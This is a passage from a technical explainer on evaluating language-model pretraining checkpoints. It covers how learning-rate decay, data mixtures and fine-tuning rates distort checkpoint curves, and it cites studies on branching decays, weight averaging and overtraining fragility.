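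A checkpoint curve can show that a particular run, on its own schedule, passed a threshold after 40 billion tokens, but this doesn't establish that the task needs 40 billion tokens. On the language tasks, the difference is small. The checkpoint is about 0.3 points behind a finished run of the same length, and doubling the text from 20 to 40 billion tokens adds about 3 points, so a finished run would probably match the checkpoint after some 37 billion tokens. On mathematics, the finished 20-billion run beats the 40-billion checkpoint on all four measures, so checkpoints could put the onset at more than twice the number of tokens a finished run would need. The error may also be larger in bigger runs, since *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) finds that decay lowers the loss more as compute grows.

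Claims about order within one run are less affected, because every task is tested on the same weights at the same learning rate. If the missing decay lowers all the scores to a similar degree, it delays all the onsets but mostly preserves their order. But in the 1-billion-parameter runs of the 2024 study on training durations, some benchmark scores jumped when the decay began and others didn't, so decay can also change the order. For example, checkpoints might put task A's onset at 30 billion tokens and task B's at 40 billion, while finished runs would need 28 billion for A and only 20 billion for B. Onsets during the decay are also doubtful, because several tasks just below the threshold may pass it together.

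Checkpoints from different model families can be at different points in their training runs even when they have seen the same number of tokens. After 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished training, while OLMo 2 has completed less than a tenth of its main stage.

### Branching off a short decay

To correct for the missing learning-rate decay, a researcher can load the checkpoint's weights and optimizer state, continue training while lowering the learning rate to zero, and test the result. This training is a separate branch and doesn't affect the main run. Because the branch trains on more text, its score should be reported at the token count where it ends. For example, to approximate a model trained on 40 billion tokens, with decay over the last fifth, the branch starts at 32 billion. If it trains on the same 8 billion tokens that the main run used next, the main run's 40-billion-token checkpoint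 is the ideal control, because only the learning rate differs.

Branching takes much less compute than training every model separately. Training ten separate models for 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a run of length *T* would take 5.5*T* in total. If each decay takes up the last 20% of a model's training, the branches take 1.1*T* and the shared constant-rate run takes 0.8*T*, for a total of 1.9*T*. With decays of 5%, the total is about 1.2*T*.

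There is good evidence that a model trained with a constant learning rate and a final decay performs about as well as one trained with cosine decay. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* compared the two schedules on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models averaged 46.26 on common benchmarks with cosine decay and 46.20 with a constant rate and a final decay over 20% of the run. In a smaller model's run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps came close to the loss reached with cosine decay. The study didn't test whether individual features appear at the same point under both schedules.

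Branches can also overturn a conclusion about training time. Earlier studies had found that models trained on more text lose more accuracy under quantization, which rounds their weights to a few bits to save memory. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with extra learning-rate decays branching off at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. The damage from rounding rose sharply during every decay and ended at a similar level each time. Most of the apparent effect of more text therefore came from the learning-rate schedule. The schedule could similarly be mistaken for an effect of more text when researchers measure classification scores instead of rounding error.

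Researchers who can't train branches can average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints, which cancels some of the noise. In the 2024 study, averages along a cosine run largely matched the losses of shorter, finished cosine runs, but averages along a constant-rate run did worse than actually decaying the learning rate. Windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best, which would cover two or three of Pythia's later checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged public checkpoints of the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and got a better model than the final one, even though they couldn't choose the spacing between checkpoints.

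### What the model read just before the save

Checkpoints can also differ in the kind of text they were trained on. In the second stage of OLMo 2's training, the mix of text changes and the learning rate falls steeply, so a jump in a classification curve during that stage has at least two possible causes.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of learning rate decay from that of the change in data. They pretrained models at a constant learning rate, then trained them on OLMo 2's second-stage mixture with or without decay. Decay alone raised the average benchmark score by 2.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.1 points in the 1-billion-parameter model. Repeating this comparison with a probe or a classification task would show how much of a late jump in performance comes from the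 learning rate schedule.

A short stretch of unusual text can affect a model in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into six branches, starting from a checkpoint at about 49 billion tokens. Each branch was trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier training, from a single source such as web pages, mathematics or safety text (harmful requests with unsafe drafts and critiques of them). After the same instruction training, all six scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

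Both branches then went through an identical round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, after which the refusal rate had fallen by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. The safety text limited the fall only when it came last, and this effect almost vanished when the final window was a few hundredths of a per cent of the size of the earlier training. A Pythia model showed the same pattern.

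The team repeated the later training with three random seeds but didn't repeat the final window, so the seeds don't show how much the result would vary if both were repeated. The safety branch trained on its text 2.3 times over, while the web branch trained on new text throughout, so repetition may have contributed to the result. The risk is probably small for most checkpoint curves, because a run that draws its batches from one shuffled mixture trains on much the same kind of text before every save. The risk is greater at the start of a new training stage.

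### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Fine-tuning has a learning rate of its own, and a rate that suits one checkpoint can be too high for another. In the one-weight model, without noise, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by

$$1-\eta a$$

With η = 0.015 and a curvature *a* of 100, the factor is −0.5 and the weight converges. If the curvature is 200, the factor is −2 and each update doubles the weight's distance from the minimum. Yano and colleagues measured average curvature two to three times higher in models whose learning rate had decayed than in models whose rate had stayed constant. Real optimizers adjust the updates to each weight, so the limit is less simple, but training can still diverge in the same way.

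Here are invented accuracies for two checkpoints, each fine-tuned at two rates:

| Fine-tuning rate | Early checkpoint (%) | Late checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84 | 90 |
| High | 86 | 82 |

Accuracy falls from 86% to 82% if a researcher chooses the high rate on the early checkpoint and reuses it on the later one, but rises from 86% to 90% if they tune the rate for each checkpoint. The late fall in RoBERTa's MNLI score could have the same cause, since all its checkpoints used the same settings.

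Tuning the learning rate doesn't always stop later checkpoints from doing worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

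Those checkpoints came from one run, so their learning rates differed. To remove that difference, the team trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero each time. They measured loss-based scores on tasks that included three kinds of classification. With a tuned learning rate, the longest pretraining hurt results on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and TREC, which sorts questions by type. For film-review sentiment, it made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting ordinary web text but not at the sentiment task.

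Does the decline mean that the model lost features? The team's simplified theory shows that it need not. A two-layer linear network of width *d* learns features of decreasing strength σ₁, σ₂ and so on, one after another. Random noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, as a crude substitute for fine-tuning. Learning feature *n* lowers the ordinary loss by σ*ₙ*² but gives the noise more to disturb, which adds 2*d*γ²σ*ₙ*. In the idealised case, the loss after the noise changes by

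$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Gaining a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, but gaining one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, so the weaker feature makes the network's score after modification worse.

The schedule may be responsible for much of this fragility in real models too. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate with a final decay. They measured how far fine-tuning rotated the hidden states. Both the rotation and the loss of general ability stayed level through the constant phase and rose sharply when the decay began. They do not claim that the decay causes the fragility. In Springer and colleagues' small models, every run decayed to zero and the longer runs were still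 more fragile. But a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low rates, so this result does not rule out an effect of the schedule.

This limits the branching remedy. Yano and colleagues found that models trained without any decay did worse before fine-tuning but better after it, beating the best decayed model by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. A branch is therefore a fair stand-in for a finished model, but its fine-tuned score includes the fragility caused by the decay. On mathematics, however, Qi and colleagues found that undecayed checkpoints did worse after fine-tuning. They list a single fine-tuning learning rate for all models of that size, whereas Yano and colleagues searched a wide range for each model, so Qi and colleagues' undecayed checkpoints may have needed a higher rate.

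When accuracy after fine-tuning falls at later checkpoints, a linear probe on the same checkpoints can help identify the cause, because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the probe's accuracy on new texts holds steady, the distinction is still decodable and the drop comes from how the model responds to fine-tuning. If the probe's accuracy also falls, the feature may have weakened, moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't detect. Probing every layer of the fine-tuned models would also show whether fine-tuning erased the distinction.
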